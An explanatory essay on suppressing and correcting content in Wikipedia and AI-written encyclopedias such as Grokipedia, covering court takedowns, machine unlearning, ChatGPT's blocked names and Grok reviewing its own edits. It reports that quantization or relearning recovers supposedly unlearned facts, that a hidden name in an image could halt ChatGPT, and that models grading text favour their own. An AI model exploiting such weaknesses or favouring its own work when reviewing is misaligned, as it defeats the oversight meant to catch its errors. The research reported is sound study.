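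Courts sometimes order Wikipedia to hide statements that its editors want to keep. The businessman Caesar DePaço sued the Wikimedia Foundation in Portugal in 2021 over the article about him, and the country's Supreme Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2023. On 4 August 2025, after further appeals in Portugal failed, Foundation staff removed four categories of content from the English article. They also hid text in versions dating from January 2021 to April 2025.

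The order also required the Wikimedia Foundation to hand over the IP and email addresses of eight editors who had added the content. The Foundation complied while it appealed to the European Court of Human Rights. In an earlier letter, it had warned that the lawsuit might be a strategic one meant to suppress well-sourced public information, and that volunteers could be held liable for summarising what newspapers had printed. DePaço argued that the material was defamatory, and the Portuguese courts largely sided with him.

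Editors disagreed about what to do with the remaining text. JPxG and colleagues describe one group who thought Wikipedia should have no article if a court prevented it from covering the subject neutrally. Others wanted to keep the article under a prominent notice that content was missing. The deletion debate ran to more than 170,000 characters within days. Wikipedia kept the article, which now carries a notice that the article no longer meets Wikipedia's standards and that the Spanish edition still has the removed content.

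When oversighters suppress text, they try not to draw attention to it, whereas this notice tells readers about the gap and how to fill it. That is a reasonable way to be honest when editors believe a court has made an article one-sided, but it would be indefensible if the missing text were someone's home address.

In an Indian case, the Foundation went further and took down a whole article. The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued in 2024 over Wikipedia's statement that it had been accused of being a propaganda tool for the government. Editors then wrote a separate article about the lawsuit, which mentioned criticism of the judge. In October 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered that article removed within 36 hours, and the Foundation blocked access to it for readers and editors.

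India's Supreme Court overturned that order on 9 May 2025, calling it "disproportionate", according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court reverses takedown order against Wikimedia on free speech grounds* (2025). The article returned soon afterwards, having been unavailable for more than six months. It could be restored because the Foundation had blocked it rather than deleted it. ANI's original complaint, about the Wikipedia article on ANI itself, continues, with the next hearing due in January 2027.

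Courts can also rule against a statement that once had a good source. In 2019 a German court found a claim in an article about a professor defamatory because the link supporting it no longer worked. The Foundation removed the text and part of the page's history from the German edition.

The Foundation does not always comply with orders to remove content. *Суд оштрафовал владельца Wikipedia на 10,8 млн руб. за неудаление контента* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that a Moscow court fined it 10.8 million roubles on 30 November 2026 for failing to delete information that Russia bans. If the Foundation obeyed every such order, the strictest government would decide what readers everywhere could see, but if it ignored them all, some people with genuine complaints would have no way to enforce a judgment.

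### An address in a machine-written biography

Suppose a machine-written encyclopedia publishes Reeve's home address, which its model found in a planning application. On Wikipedia, an editor would cut the address, email the oversighters and wait, perhaps for a few hours. On a machine-written site, the address would have to be hidden in several layers, some of them outside the owner's control.

The company can easily delete the address from the stored page and from any older versions it keeps. But the planning application is still online, so the model may find it again and put the address back the next time it revises the entry. The company therefore needs a list of things the model must not publish, which would itself be a store of private information. It could store a one-way code computed from each address instead, but the codes for "14 Mill Lane" and "14 Mill Ln" would not match unless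 a program first put both addresses into a standard form. A general rule against publishing home addresses would be simpler and would also protect people who never complain.

The second layer is the log of suggested corrections, which is public on Grokipedia. If Reeve wrote "please remove 14 Mill Lane, where I live with my son", she could publish the address again and confirm that it is correct. Wikipedia takes such requests by email to prevent this. A machine-written encyclopedia could easily do the same, and a language model could scan suggestions for private details before they reach the log. Someone would also have to be able to hide any entry the scan missed.

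Search engines keep their own copies of pages, so the address can still appear in results after the page has changed. The engine normally updates its copy when it next visits the page. Reeve doesn't have to wait, because Google accepts requests to remove results that show a person's home address. Other search engines, and web archives such as the Wayback Machine, each need a separate request.

AI assistants that search the web can also repeat the address. Nobody can take back the answers they have already given, but removing the address from the page and the search results helps a lot with future questions, because the assistants will no longer find it there.

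### Taking a fact out of a model

The address may also be in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that a model adjusts as it learns from text. This can happen only if a company collected the page as training data, and text that appears there only once often can't be retrieved from the model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) showed that models are more likely to repeat a passage word for word if it occurred many times in their training data, so every site that copies Reeve's biography raises the risk. An encyclopedia like LLMpedia, whose articles come from a model's memory alone, could then publish the address again without consulting any page.

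Removing the address from a model's weights is harder than removing it from a page, because no single weight contains it. A company could train a new model without the page, but this costs far too much to do for one person. Machine unlearning methods are cheaper, and change an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text. A common approach trains the model to do badly on the text it should forget, while training it on other text so that it keeps its general abilities.

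A model trained to forget information can pass a test and still hold that information. In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Quantization means rounding a model's weights so that it needs less memory, and people routinely do it to run models on cheaper hardware. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their usefulness kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, and 83% after heavy rounding. These methods had changed each model only slightly to avoid damaging its other abilities, and rounding wiped out many of the changes.

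Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger got a similar result with a different method in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They trained models further on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that could not be worked out from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which means the facts were still in the weights.

A more thorough method is to train a fresh model to imitate the answers of one that has gone through unlearning, as Bruce Lee and colleagues did in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Their new model learned the visible behaviour without most of the hidden knowledge, so that knowledge was much harder to recover. But this takes a large part of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch, so it might suit a company that handles thousands of removal requests in one batch.

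The most reliable approach is to leave the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with text about biological weapons. The filtered models resisted extensive later attempts to teach them the subject, but they could still use the information if someone supplied it. Similarly, a filtered model would not have learned Reeve's address but would repeat it if a web search turned up the planning application.

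Even shallow unlearning could keep Reeve's address from a neighbour who types a question into a chatbot, because the attacks that recovered unlearned facts required access to the model's weights or the ability to train it further. It would be little help if the company had released the weights for anyone to download. The company also couldn't change copies that people had already downloaded, just as Wikipedia can't change the copies of its pages on other sites.

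### Names that ChatGPT would not write

A company can also block certain words as a model writes them, without changing the model's weights. In late November 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it reached the name "David Mayer", even if the question was harmless. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could write it again within days.

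Users soon found other names with the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made false accusations against both, which suggests that OpenAI blocked their names to stop it from repeating the accusations. OpenAI did not publish a list of blocked names or its reasons for choosing them, and the other blocks remained after it restored Mayer's name.

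The filter was a crude form of suppression because it hid everything about a person, including accurate information, whereas Wikipedia's oversighters hide only particular versions of a page. The filter also affected everyone who shared the name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to write the pupil's school report. The secrecy failed too, because the abrupt error prompted people to look for more blocked names.

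The filter was also open to abuse. The researcher Riley Goodside showed that an image containing the name "David Mayer" in barely legible type could stop ChatGPT in the middle of a conversation. In principle, a website could have hidden a blocked name in its pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them.

A narrower filter could block only the combination of Reeve's name and her address, or a particular false accusation, and let the model write everything else. A second model could recognise the claim when it is reworded, which a list of banned phrases would miss. As with Wikipedia's oversighters, there would still need to be a private way to request the filter, a record that people other than its author can inspect, and somebody with the power to lift it if it turns out to be a mistake, as happened with David Mayer.

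## Checking a change before or after readers see it

An encyclopedia would need to hide less material if somebody checked each change before readers saw it. Under this kind of review before publication, readers keep seeing the old version until somebody approves the new one. Wikipedia normally uses review after publication, in which a change goes live at once and other editors check it if they notice it.

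### Delay, labour and exposure

When a change is reviewed after publication, the number of readers exposed to an error depends on how busy the page is and how long the error stays up. If 60,000 people an hour are reading about a senator who is in the news, a false report of his death that stays up for five minutes reaches about 5,000 of them. If five people a day look up Anna Reeve, the invented charity director, a false accusation of theft that stays up for 120 days, as long as the hoax about Seigenthaler did, reaches only 600. But the senator's readers will soon learn from the news that he is alive, while Reeve's readers may include donors who never find out that the accusation was false.

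Review before publication spares readers any error that the reviewer catches, but it also delays good changes, and each change stays in the queue until somebody reads and approves it. Editors who check changes after publication can skip one without holding anything up. Waiting for review can also hurt the person described. If Reeve has no account and deletes the accusation herself, the accusation stays on display until someone approves her deletion.

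Neither kind of check catches an error that the reviewer doesn't recognise. A volunteer looking for vandalism would have stopped an obscenity in Seigenthaler's article, but might well have approved a sober sentence falsely saying he had lived in the Soviet Union.

### The dispute over flagged revisions

In May 2008, German Wikipedia introduced review before publication, using software called Flagged Revisions. When a new or unregistered user changes an article, readers still see the last version that a trusted user marked as checked. The mark means only that the version contains no obvious vandalism. After a year's trial, German editors voted 905 to 362 to keep the system, according to *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024).

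In January 2009, more than 11,000 German Wikipedia articles had changes waiting for a reviewer. The Signpost's *Jimbo requests that developers turn on Flagged Revisions* (2009) reported that about 4,500 of them had waited more than a week, and that the longest wait was 18 days. Jimmy Wales thought a wait of more than a week would be unacceptable on English Wikipedia.

He had a recent reason to want the system there. On 20 January 2009 Senator Edward Kennedy, who had a brain tumour, suffered a seizure at a lunch after Barack Obama's inauguration. Somebody without an account edited his article to say, falsely, that he "was removed in a wheelchair, and died shortly after". Another anonymous edit falsely reported the death of Senator Robert Byrd. Editors undid the Kennedy edit within five minutes and the Byrd edit within four.

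The next day Wales asked the Wikimedia Foundation to switch on Flagged Revisions for the English edition. Administrators could already have prevented the false reports by semi-protecting the pages, which stops new and unregistered users from editing. But The Independent's *Premature obituaries may force new Wikipedia rules* quotes Wales objecting that this was a breaking news story and he wanted newcomers to be able to take part. Flagged Revisions would have let them edit but hidden their changes from readers until someone had reviewed them.

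His opponents thought the delay would drive those same newcomers away. One argued that Wikipedia's future depended on people who stumble on an article, fix it and "get hooked", which is less likely if the fix doesn't appear. Others feared backlogs like the German one, or objected that the proposal didn't specify which pages it would cover. A poll closed with 429 in favour and 281 against, or about 60% support. The Foundation's deputy director had earlier said that such a change generally needed at least two thirds. An editor asked the Arbitration Committee to rule whether Wales could override the result, but the committee declined the case almost unanimously.

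The two false reports of death were also a weak argument for his proposal. Review after publication works best on heavily watched pages like these, so the errors lasted only minutes. The hoax about Seigenthaler was a stronger argument.

### The plan that newspapers reported

In March 2009, nearly 80% of participants in a second poll approved a narrower plan, a two-month trial in which administrators could hold back new users' changes to pages that already qualified for protection. According to the approved text, there was no consensus for doing this to all biographies of living people.

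On 24 August The New York Times nevertheless reported that, within weeks, an experienced editor would have to approve every public change to an article about a living person. Hundreds of outlets repeated the story. *Misleading media storm over flagged revisions* (BanyanTree, 2009) found that almost none of them described the approved proposal accurately. Even the Foundation's deputy director got it wrong in a post on the Foundation's blog, which he later corrected.

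Some editors suspected that the Foundation wanted the broader scheme and hoped volunteers would eventually accept it. Wales had argued for special treatment of living people. But in 2009 no one asked editors to approve a scheme covering all biographies of living people, so English Wikipedia had not adopted the most widely reported safeguard for them.

The trial began in June 2010 under the name "pending changes" and covered 1,409 pages. *Pending changes poll, Public policy classes, Payment schemes debate, and more* (Resident Mario and Bayer, 2010) reported that unregistered users made fewer than one change a day on average on 84% of them. Reviewers therefore had little to do on most pages, but the trial also attracted few of the newcomers it was meant to let in. On the busiest pages, editors undid more than half of the changes by unregistered users. The figure was 88% for the page on Alvin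 Greene, an unknown who had unexpectedly won a Democratic primary for the US Senate that June.

Afterwards editors voted by about 65% to 35% to keep the system in some form, but disagreed about which. One option was to extend it to every biography of a living person. The Signpost reported that Wales, whom the Foundation had asked to interpret the poll, saw "absolutely no consensus for simply turning the system off". Editors took it off every page in 2011 anyway, and agreed in 2012 to bring it back.

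Wikipedia still uses pending changes as a kind of page protection. An administrator can apply it to an article with a record of vandalism or of breaches of the living-persons policy, and changes by new and unregistered users are then held until a volunteer with reviewing rights checks them. Reviewers look for obvious problems but do not guarantee accuracy. Because a page usually needs such a record to qualify, the system does little for people like Seigenthaler, whose article contained the false text from its first version and attracted no later vandalism.

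The fears about newcomers were mostly exaggerated. In an earlier statistical study of 17 large editions, Tran and colleagues found that Flagged Revisions was very effective at keeping poor changes out of sight. It had at most moderate effects on how much people contributed, though there was some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts. Yet in 2017, when 25 editions had installed it, the Foundation stopped offering it to new ones. To find out why, the researchers read archived debates and interviewed seven administrators and moderators. They concluded that a system can work well by its own measures and still fail because it clashes with a community's customs and changes the work its volunteers must do.

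### What bots already did

Wikipedia's edit filters automatically check a change when somebody tries to save it, using simple rules that volunteers write. A filter can block the change, warn its author or tag it for later attention. Filters therefore already checked some changes before publication on English Wikipedia, though only for patterns such as a long run of repeated letters or the removal of most of a page.

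Other programs work after publication. The Foundation built a service called ORES, which used machine learning to estimate the probability that a change was damaging, so that volunteers could first check the changes most likely to be damaging. ClueBot NG, a bot that volunteers have run since 2010, undoes changes itself. It learned from edits that people had sorted into vandalism and honest work. Its operators set the score at which it acts so that it would wrongly undo about one good change in a thousand, and they estimated that it would then catch about 40% of vandalism. They could have caught more vandalism by letting the bot undo more good changes.

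Even a low rate of false alarms does some harm. Tran and colleagues cite evidence that automated tools made Wikipedia less pleasant for newcomers and contributed to a fall in the number of active editors. But an editor can undo anything ClueBot NG does and report the mistake to its operators.

These programs judge whether a change looks like vandalism. They don't check whether a source supports a claim, so a well-written false claim with a citation would usually get past them. A language model can compare the claim with the source and give a reason for its verdict.

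### Grok as the reviewer

Until its review process halted in April 2026, Grok appeared to have removed the main drawbacks of review before publication. It reviewed a typical suggestion in about three minutes, compared with 18 days for the oldest changes in German Wikipedia's queue, and needed no volunteers. But its load was light. Hadad and colleagues counted 13,116 changes proposed by 4,506 people in the first four weeks, about as many as Wikipedia's editors make in an hour and a quarter.

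Grok's review also covered only changes to articles. Only Grok had read the articles before they were published, so a reader's request to remove a false claim had to pass a review even though no person had checked the claim.

*Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), the Tow Center's analysis in Columbia Journalism Review, reported that Grok made more than three quarters of the suggestions. DiResta and Robertson later calculated a lower share, 57.8%, probably because their sample includes months when Grok had stopped making suggestions. According to the Tow Center, Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

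These rates give no sign that Grok favoured its own proposals. They don't show that it judged well either, because suggestions from people and from Grok may have differed in quality. An acceptance rate of 70% isn't unusually high. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) found that reviewers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, accepted 84% of 3.9 million suggested edits. They were more likely to reject larger changes, as one would expect if they were reading them.

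Some of Grok's refusals were sensible. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez declined an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, citing his "sexually exploitative rhetoric", Grok proposed adding this to her entry. It then rejected its own proposal because the addition would favour "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance". A Wikipedia editor applying the rule on due weight would probably have left it out too. In December 2025 Robert Hart of The Verge found repeated requests to understate the number of people murdered in the Holocaust, and Grok had rejected them all.

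But in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, Hart (2025) found that the wording of a request could decide the outcome. Musk's entry quoted him linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates. When one user asked for someone to verify the claim, Grok refused at length, calling this unnecessary. When it received a similar request in different words, it agreed and added the kind of information it had just refused to add. Grok also dealt separately with many requests about Musk's transgender daughter and left a mixture of names and pronouns in the entry.

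Grok also contradicted itself about a source. A volunteer asked it to correct Charlie Savage's entry, using his blog post about the entry's errors. Grok rejected the request partly because the post was self-published by the subject, who might be biased. When she made a narrower request about the Clinesmith passage and added a Department of Justice press release, Grok called the same post "reliable as it originates from the subject of the article", Savage reports.

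The different outcomes are defensible, because the second request identified one claim and came with independent evidence of the date. Grok's two verdicts on the blog post are harder to reconcile, because it treated the subject's authorship as a fault in one reply and a merit in the next. Wikipedia's rule would have resolved the matter by allowing Savage to be cited on his own work but not for claims about other people.

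Grok's consistency is also hard to measure from its public log, because the log began to show many accepted suggestions as rejected after the mass rewrite of March 2026. In launch week, Grok approved all ten suggestions for the actress Prunella Scales's entry. Nine now appear as rejected, though the article seems to include the changes, according to DiResta and Robertson. Acceptance rates calculated from the current log could therefore be too low.

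Human reviewers are inconsistent as well. The Berkman Klein Center's *Content and Conduct*, a study of how Wikipedia's editors deal with harmful material, found that they removed most of it quickly but applied the guidelines unevenly, because each editor decides alone. Wikipedia editors who disagree can see each other's decisions and argue until one rule prevails, but two people who received opposite answers from Grok had no such discussion to join.

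### Testing models on Wikipedia's policies

A log of real decisions rarely shows which ones were right, but researchers can test a model's accuracy on cases whose answers they already know.

In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to tell neutral sentences from biased ones that Wikipedia's editors had corrected. The models were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they rewrote biased sentences, they removed most of the words that editors had removed but also changed much that editors had left alone. Newer models have replaced those, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

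*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, on vandalism. The system it describes retrieves relevant passages from a policy and has two copies of a model argue over whether a text breaks it. A third copy reads the argument and gives a verdict. The researchers had built the system to detect unsafe chatbot answers. When they replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's, without further training, it correctly classified 90 of 100 edits from a 2010 collection.

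This is a good result for a system not designed for the task, but half of the test edits were vandalism, a much higher share than Wikipedia receives. If five edits in every 100 are vandalism and the system judges 90% of both good and bad edits correctly, it will catch four or five of the bad edits and wrongly flag nine or ten good ones, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. ClueBot NG's operators avoided this high share of false alarms by letting most vandalism through. Vandalism is also easier to detect than a misread source, and the test edits came from a public 2010 collection that may have been in the models' training data.

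In a May 2026 experiment, *Beyond Similarity* tested models on neutrality by giving them one sentence and several excerpts from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The model had to apply whatever it could without adding facts, viewpoints or sources, and return the sentence unchanged if no excerpt helped. This method suits a phrase such as "the brilliant surgeon", where the problem is the wording. It can't settle whether the surgeon's divorce deserves a paragraph, because that depends on the rest of the article and on what other sources have published. It also can't show that a neutral sentence is false.

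No published experiment seems to have tested how well AI makes the decision that matters most to living people, which is whether a source supports a contentious claim and is about the right person. Researchers could easily build a test from Wikipedia's edit history. Editors have removed many thousands of such claims and explained why, and researchers could mix these with claims that survived a challenge. The removals would have to be recent, since a model's training data might include older ones.

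### Machine suggestions that people accepted or refused

The Wikimedia Foundation and EPFL, a Swiss university, tried using a model called Descartes to suggest the short descriptions that appear under article titles in search results, such as "Territory of Canada" for Yukon. Editors using the description tool in Wikipedia's Android app could look at two suggestions and accept one, change it or write their own.

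*Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (Šakota, Brant and colleagues, 2026) reports that 375 editors received suggestions for 3,968 articles over six weeks. Editors who agreed to detailed logging used 23% of the suggestions unchanged and 14% after altering them, and left 62% unused. The 62% overstates how many they disliked, because it includes suggestions that nobody opened.

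Volunteers then graded the results from 1 to 5. The machine-written descriptions that editors had accepted averaged 4.1 and the human-written ones 4.2. In English the gap was wider, at 4.0 against 4.5. The graders also stated whether they would undo or rewrite each description:

| Description | Would undo | Would rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Editor accepted a suggestion from Descartes | 2.3% | 25.0% |
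| Editor could see a suggestion but wrote their own | 5.7% | 38.4% |
| Editor had no suggestion available | 15.0% | 25.8% |

These figures measure Descartes and the editors together, because the graders scored machine text only if an editor had already chosen it. The editors contributed a lot. Descriptions accepted by people with more than 50 edits averaged 4.4, while those accepted by less experienced people averaged 3.6. A site that published every suggestion, with no editor choosing among them, should expect worse results.

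The team was more cautious about biographies of living people. During the pilot, only editors with at least 50 edits received suggestions for them. Afterwards the researchers recommended leaving these biographies out of any full release, even though their checks had raised no particular concerns. A short description is only a few words long, but calling someone a "convicted fraudster" instead of a "businessman" in a search result could do more damage than a paragraph in the article. The researchers also recommended showing a date only if the article contained it, because wrong dates were a common complaint.

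In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors who draft text with chatbots described a similar role for themselves, as gatekeepers. They complained that the models' text often broke the policies on neutrality, verifiability and original research, and tended to sound promotional. One heavily edited whatever the model produced before publishing it. English Wikipedia now largely bans AI-written text, which also spares other volunteers from checking the work of less careful editors.

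### Whether a model can be its own second reader

A second reader is useful because they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a writer makes 50 errors. If a reviewer misses a fifth of them, 10 reach the public. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes for the same reasons and misses four fifths, 40 do. The value of having Grok review its own text therefore depends on how much its errors as a reviewer overlap with its errors as a writer.

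The overlap is probably large. A model that learned a false fact in training will treat it as true both when writing and when reviewing. If Savage is right that Grok's instructions push it to find conservative criticism, a reviewer with the same instructions may treat an invented controversy as an improvement. Models can also favour their own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models asked to grade summaries tended to prefer their own, especially if they were good at recognising them.

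The best evidence on the other side is that Grok rejected a third of its own suggestions. The same model can reach different conclusions, and catch its own mistakes, when it is given a different task. Grok seems to have searched X for news when editing, and when reviewing it checked whether that news belonged in an encyclopedia. The item about Ocasio-Cortez failed that check for a good reason.

However, a reviewer that rejected suggestions at random could also turn down a third of them, so that rate doesn't show that Grok judges them well. The two requests about Rome suggest that chance or phrasing influenced some verdicts. xAI could measure this privately by submitting each suggestion 20 times in different words and counting how often the verdict changed. It could also plant known errors in some of Grok's drafts and in some written by people, and see whether Grok missed more in its own.

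If Grok's errors are random, an easy remedy is to take a majority vote of several verdicts. For example, if each verdict is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. But if Grok is wrong because it learned something false, all five verdicts will probably be wrong in the same way, and the vote will only make the error look more certain.

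Using another company's model as the reviewer helps with some of these shared errors, because it would have different instructions and no preference for Grok's prose. But AI companies train their models on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

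Giving a reviewer new evidence improves a check more than switching to a different model. A reviewer that reads the cited page can discover that the page doesn't mention Savage, even if the same model wrote the claim. Saeed and Razniewski's checker for LLMpedia was more independent still, because it gathered its own evidence. A model with a source found independently of the draft can provide a real second check on a factual claim. Using the same model as reviewer is harder to justify for questions of judgement, such as whether to name a suspect, because no document contains the answer and the model would bring the same inclinations to writing and reviewing.

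An encyclopedia could send those questions to a person. Grokipedia was adding about 17,000 articles a day. If one in five concerned a living person and needed five minutes of human attention, the checking would take about 283 hours a day, or the work of about 35 people, which a company like xAI could easily afford.

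## Redress: how the person described gets an error corrected

Even if xAI paid 35 people to check biographies, they would miss some errors, and the person described is often the first to notice them. Redress means the ways in which that person can get an error corrected. Four questions help to judge it:

1. Can the person put the complaint to someone, or something, with the power to change the article?
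2. Does the decider give reasons that the person can answer?
3. Can the person take a refusal to a different decider?
4. Does the correction last after the person has stopped checking?

A site that granted every request would do well on all four, but it would let a fraudster erase his conviction from his article. A good system therefore has to refuse some requests, and it will sometimes refuse a person who is right but can't prove it.

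### Complaining to Wikipedia

Suppose Anna Reeve, the invented charity director, reads in her Wikipedia article that she is divorced, though she has never been married. She can complain in several ways.

| Route | Who responds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the article herself | Any editor who notices | Editors discourage it for all but very obvious errors |
| A request on the article's talk page | Whoever watches the page | Possibly nobody watches it |
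| A help tag on her own user talk page | An administrator | She has to know that the tag exists |
| The living-persons noticeboard | Editors with no stake in the article | She should normally try the talk page first |
| An email to Wikipedia | A volunteer | The volunteer may send her back to the talk page |
| A request to the Wikimedia Foundation | The Foundation's staff | They rarely overrule editors |

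Editors discourage people from writing about themselves because it is a conflict of interest. Reagle's *Factoids for Wikipedia* (2015) quoted advice that subjects could fix very obvious errors themselves but should otherwise ask somebody else. Many people think the rule is stricter. Adair, who founded a fact-checking site, thought his own article emphasised the wrong events, but he left it alone because he understood that Wikipedia prohibits people from editing their own biographies. He could have suggested changes on the talk page, and if he didn't use that route, Reeve may not find it either.

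A talk-page request also depends on somebody reading it, and few people may watch the article on a small charity's director. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons noticeboard is a better place to find help, because editors go there to look for problems. They ask people to link to the change that introduced defamatory text rather than copy the text onto the noticeboard. A bot archives sections older than seven days, so a complaint that nobody takes up leaves the noticeboard after about a week, though Reeve could post it again.

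Email suits people who have never edited Wikipedia. The Volunteer Response Team, a group of experienced editors, answers it. The team's Wikipedia page says they refer most ordinary editorial questions back to the site but may give more active help with defamation, privacy and requests from the subjects of articles. In January 2026 The Signpost compared their work to customer service, since they mostly explain things and direct people elsewhere, and added that a reply from a Wikipedia address feels official to outsiders. But the writer is a volunteer, whose view of what the article should contain counts no more than any other editor's.

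The Wikimedia Foundation takes much the same approach. In its report for the second half of 2024, it wrote that users should decide what belongs on its sites "whenever legally possible". Its first such report, published in 2014, covered two years in which it received 304 general requests to remove content and granted none, according to MarTech's *Wikimedia Foundation Granted Zero Of 304 Content Removal Requests Since 2012*. From July to December 2025 it received 532 requests to alter or remove content, about seven times the earlier rate if the two reports counted requests in the same way. Only one of the 532 relied on the right to erasure, which lets people have their personal data deleted under European law.

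The Foundation refused all 304 requests, but that doesn't show that the system lacks redress, because the Foundation doesn't count what volunteers do. If Reeve complains on the noticeboard and an editor deletes the divorce that afternoon, her case never appears in the Foundation's figures. If she writes to the Foundation first, its staff explain how Wikipedia works and how to approach the volunteers, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Frequently asked questions*. Nobody seems to have measured how many subjects get what they ask for from volunteers, or how long they wait.

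Wikipedia does better on the other three questions. An editor who refuses Reeve's request on a talk page normally explains why, since other editors can challenge a refusal given without reasons. She can then go to the noticeboard, where different people will look at the case, or ask for a wider discussion. Any editor could later put the divorce back in the article, but the revision history would show who had removed it and why, and whoever restored it would need a reliable source.

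### Philip Roth's word

In 2012 the American novelist Philip Roth objected to a statement in Wikipedia's article about his novel *The Human Stain*. The main character is a professor who has hidden his Black ancestry and loses his job after people take one of his remarks as racist. The article said the novel was allegedly inspired by the life of Anatole Broyard, a literary critic who had concealed his own Black ancestry. Roth said this was false and that the idea came from an incident involving his friend Melvin Tumin, a sociologist at Princeton. In 1985 Tumin asked his class whether two students who had never turned up were "spooks". He meant ghosts, but the word is also a racial slur, and he spent months defending himself.

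Someone acting for Roth asked Wikipedia to remove the statement. In a reply dated 25 August 2012, Wikipedia accepted that an author is the greatest authority on his own work, "but we require secondary sources". Roth answered on 7 September with an open letter on The New Yorker's website. Editors then added his account to the article.

The refusal was defensible, even though nobody could know better than Roth what had inspired him. Readers can't check a private email, and editors can't always tell who sent it. If a subject's private word were enough to remove a statement, subjects could remove true statements too. Reviewers had also compared the character with Broyard, and an article could accurately report that even though Roth had somebody else in mind.

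The reply was nevertheless stricter than it needed to be. Wikipedia's rules let editors cite what people publish about themselves, within limits, and Roth's account of his own inspiration mostly fits those limits. The letter in The New Yorker was not a secondary source either, since Roth wrote it. His email was unpublished, but that was easy to fix. Reagle used to offer to correct people's biographies if they gave him something to cite, even a web page made for the purpose. If the volunteer had suggested this, Roth could have posted a paragraph on a page of his own.

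Reeve would not need even that if the divorce claim had no source, because whoever wants to keep the claim has to provide one. Roth had a harder case because published reviews supported the comparison. He was also able to publish his complaint in The New Yorker, which few people can do. The outcome was reasonable, with the article including both the reviewers' reading and Roth's denial, but he had asked for the statement to be removed.

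### Persuading Grok

On Grokipedia, the person described doesn't have to find an editor. In January 2026 Nuseir Yassin, who makes videos as Nas Daily, found a 10,000-word entry about his career. He thought it was about 95% accurate, but it said he had married and divorced, and he had never been married. IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* reports his account of the correction. He said he pointed out the sentence and typed a short correction, Grok searched through hours of his content, and the corrected text went up almost at once. He was pleased that he hadn't had to beg "an anonymous editor".

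This is about as good as redress can be for the person concerned, though it rests on Yassin's own account. Such success was probably not rare, since CJR reported that Grok accepted most of the changes people suggested in those months. But Yassin had a large public record for Grok to search, which many people lack. If Reeve told Grok that she had never married, it might find no evidence either way and would have to choose between her unverified message and the sentence it had written. A Wikipedia editor would delete an unsourced claim that she had divorced without having to decide whom to believe.

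Savage's case is an example of a refusal. Around the start of February 2026, a volunteer using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont sent Grok his objections. She was an experienced Wikipedia editor who had already submitted more than 100 suggestions to Grokipedia.

Grok turned down her first request partly because it considered Savage's blog post unreliable. She had also proposed no specific changes, her request went well beyond the section heading she had highlighted, and Grok found no independent source that confirmed the errors. Savage thought requiring independent confirmation was reasonable as a general policy but impossible to satisfy in his case. Someone can correct a wrong date by citing a source that gives the right one, but there is usually no article saying that an event never happened.

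He got around the problem because the invented article about Clinesmith supposedly quoted a plea agreement that did not yet exist. Belmont tried again, asking only about that passage and including the press release that proved this, and Grok deleted the passage. If Grok had invented an undated quarrel between Savage and a colleague, no press release could have disproved it.

Belmont could therefore use Grok's reasons to write a better request. But the same model considered her second request, so it was not really an appeal. On Wikipedia she could have asked editors who had played no part in the first decision. One advantage of asking the same model is that it doesn't lose patience. Savage went on to submit requests himself, though he felt uncomfortable editing his own entry, and eventually persuaded Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims. That many complaints on a Wikipedia noticeboard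 might have irritated the volunteers there.

It also took considerable skill. Savage reads legal documents for a living and had help from someone who knew how Grok handled suggestions. DiResta, who asked Grok to change the claim that her team had censored 22 million tweets, researches online misinformation professionally. In *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), she described the entry as two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane.

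Because each suggestion concerns a highlighted passage, a correction may also leave the same error elsewhere in the entry, especially if the entry is long and repetitive. Adair's entry describes PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gives his academic title four times. If the title were wrong, he might have to submit four requests.

### When the decisions stopped

In the summer of 2026 DiResta noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. She and Ronald Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a suggestion on a dull one. SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June, and its Grokipedia page didn't mention this. Other readers had already suggested adding it, some of them the day after the sale. All the suggestions were still labelled "in review".

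DiResta and Robertson then checked whether popular pages did any better. Grokipedia doesn't publish a list of its most-read pages, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles that contain a given word. They searched one at a time for the 10,000 most common words in the titles of 5.9 million pages, which gave them more than 300,000 pages. They analysed 34,519 pages that had at least one suggested edit, which had 225,496 suggestions in total.

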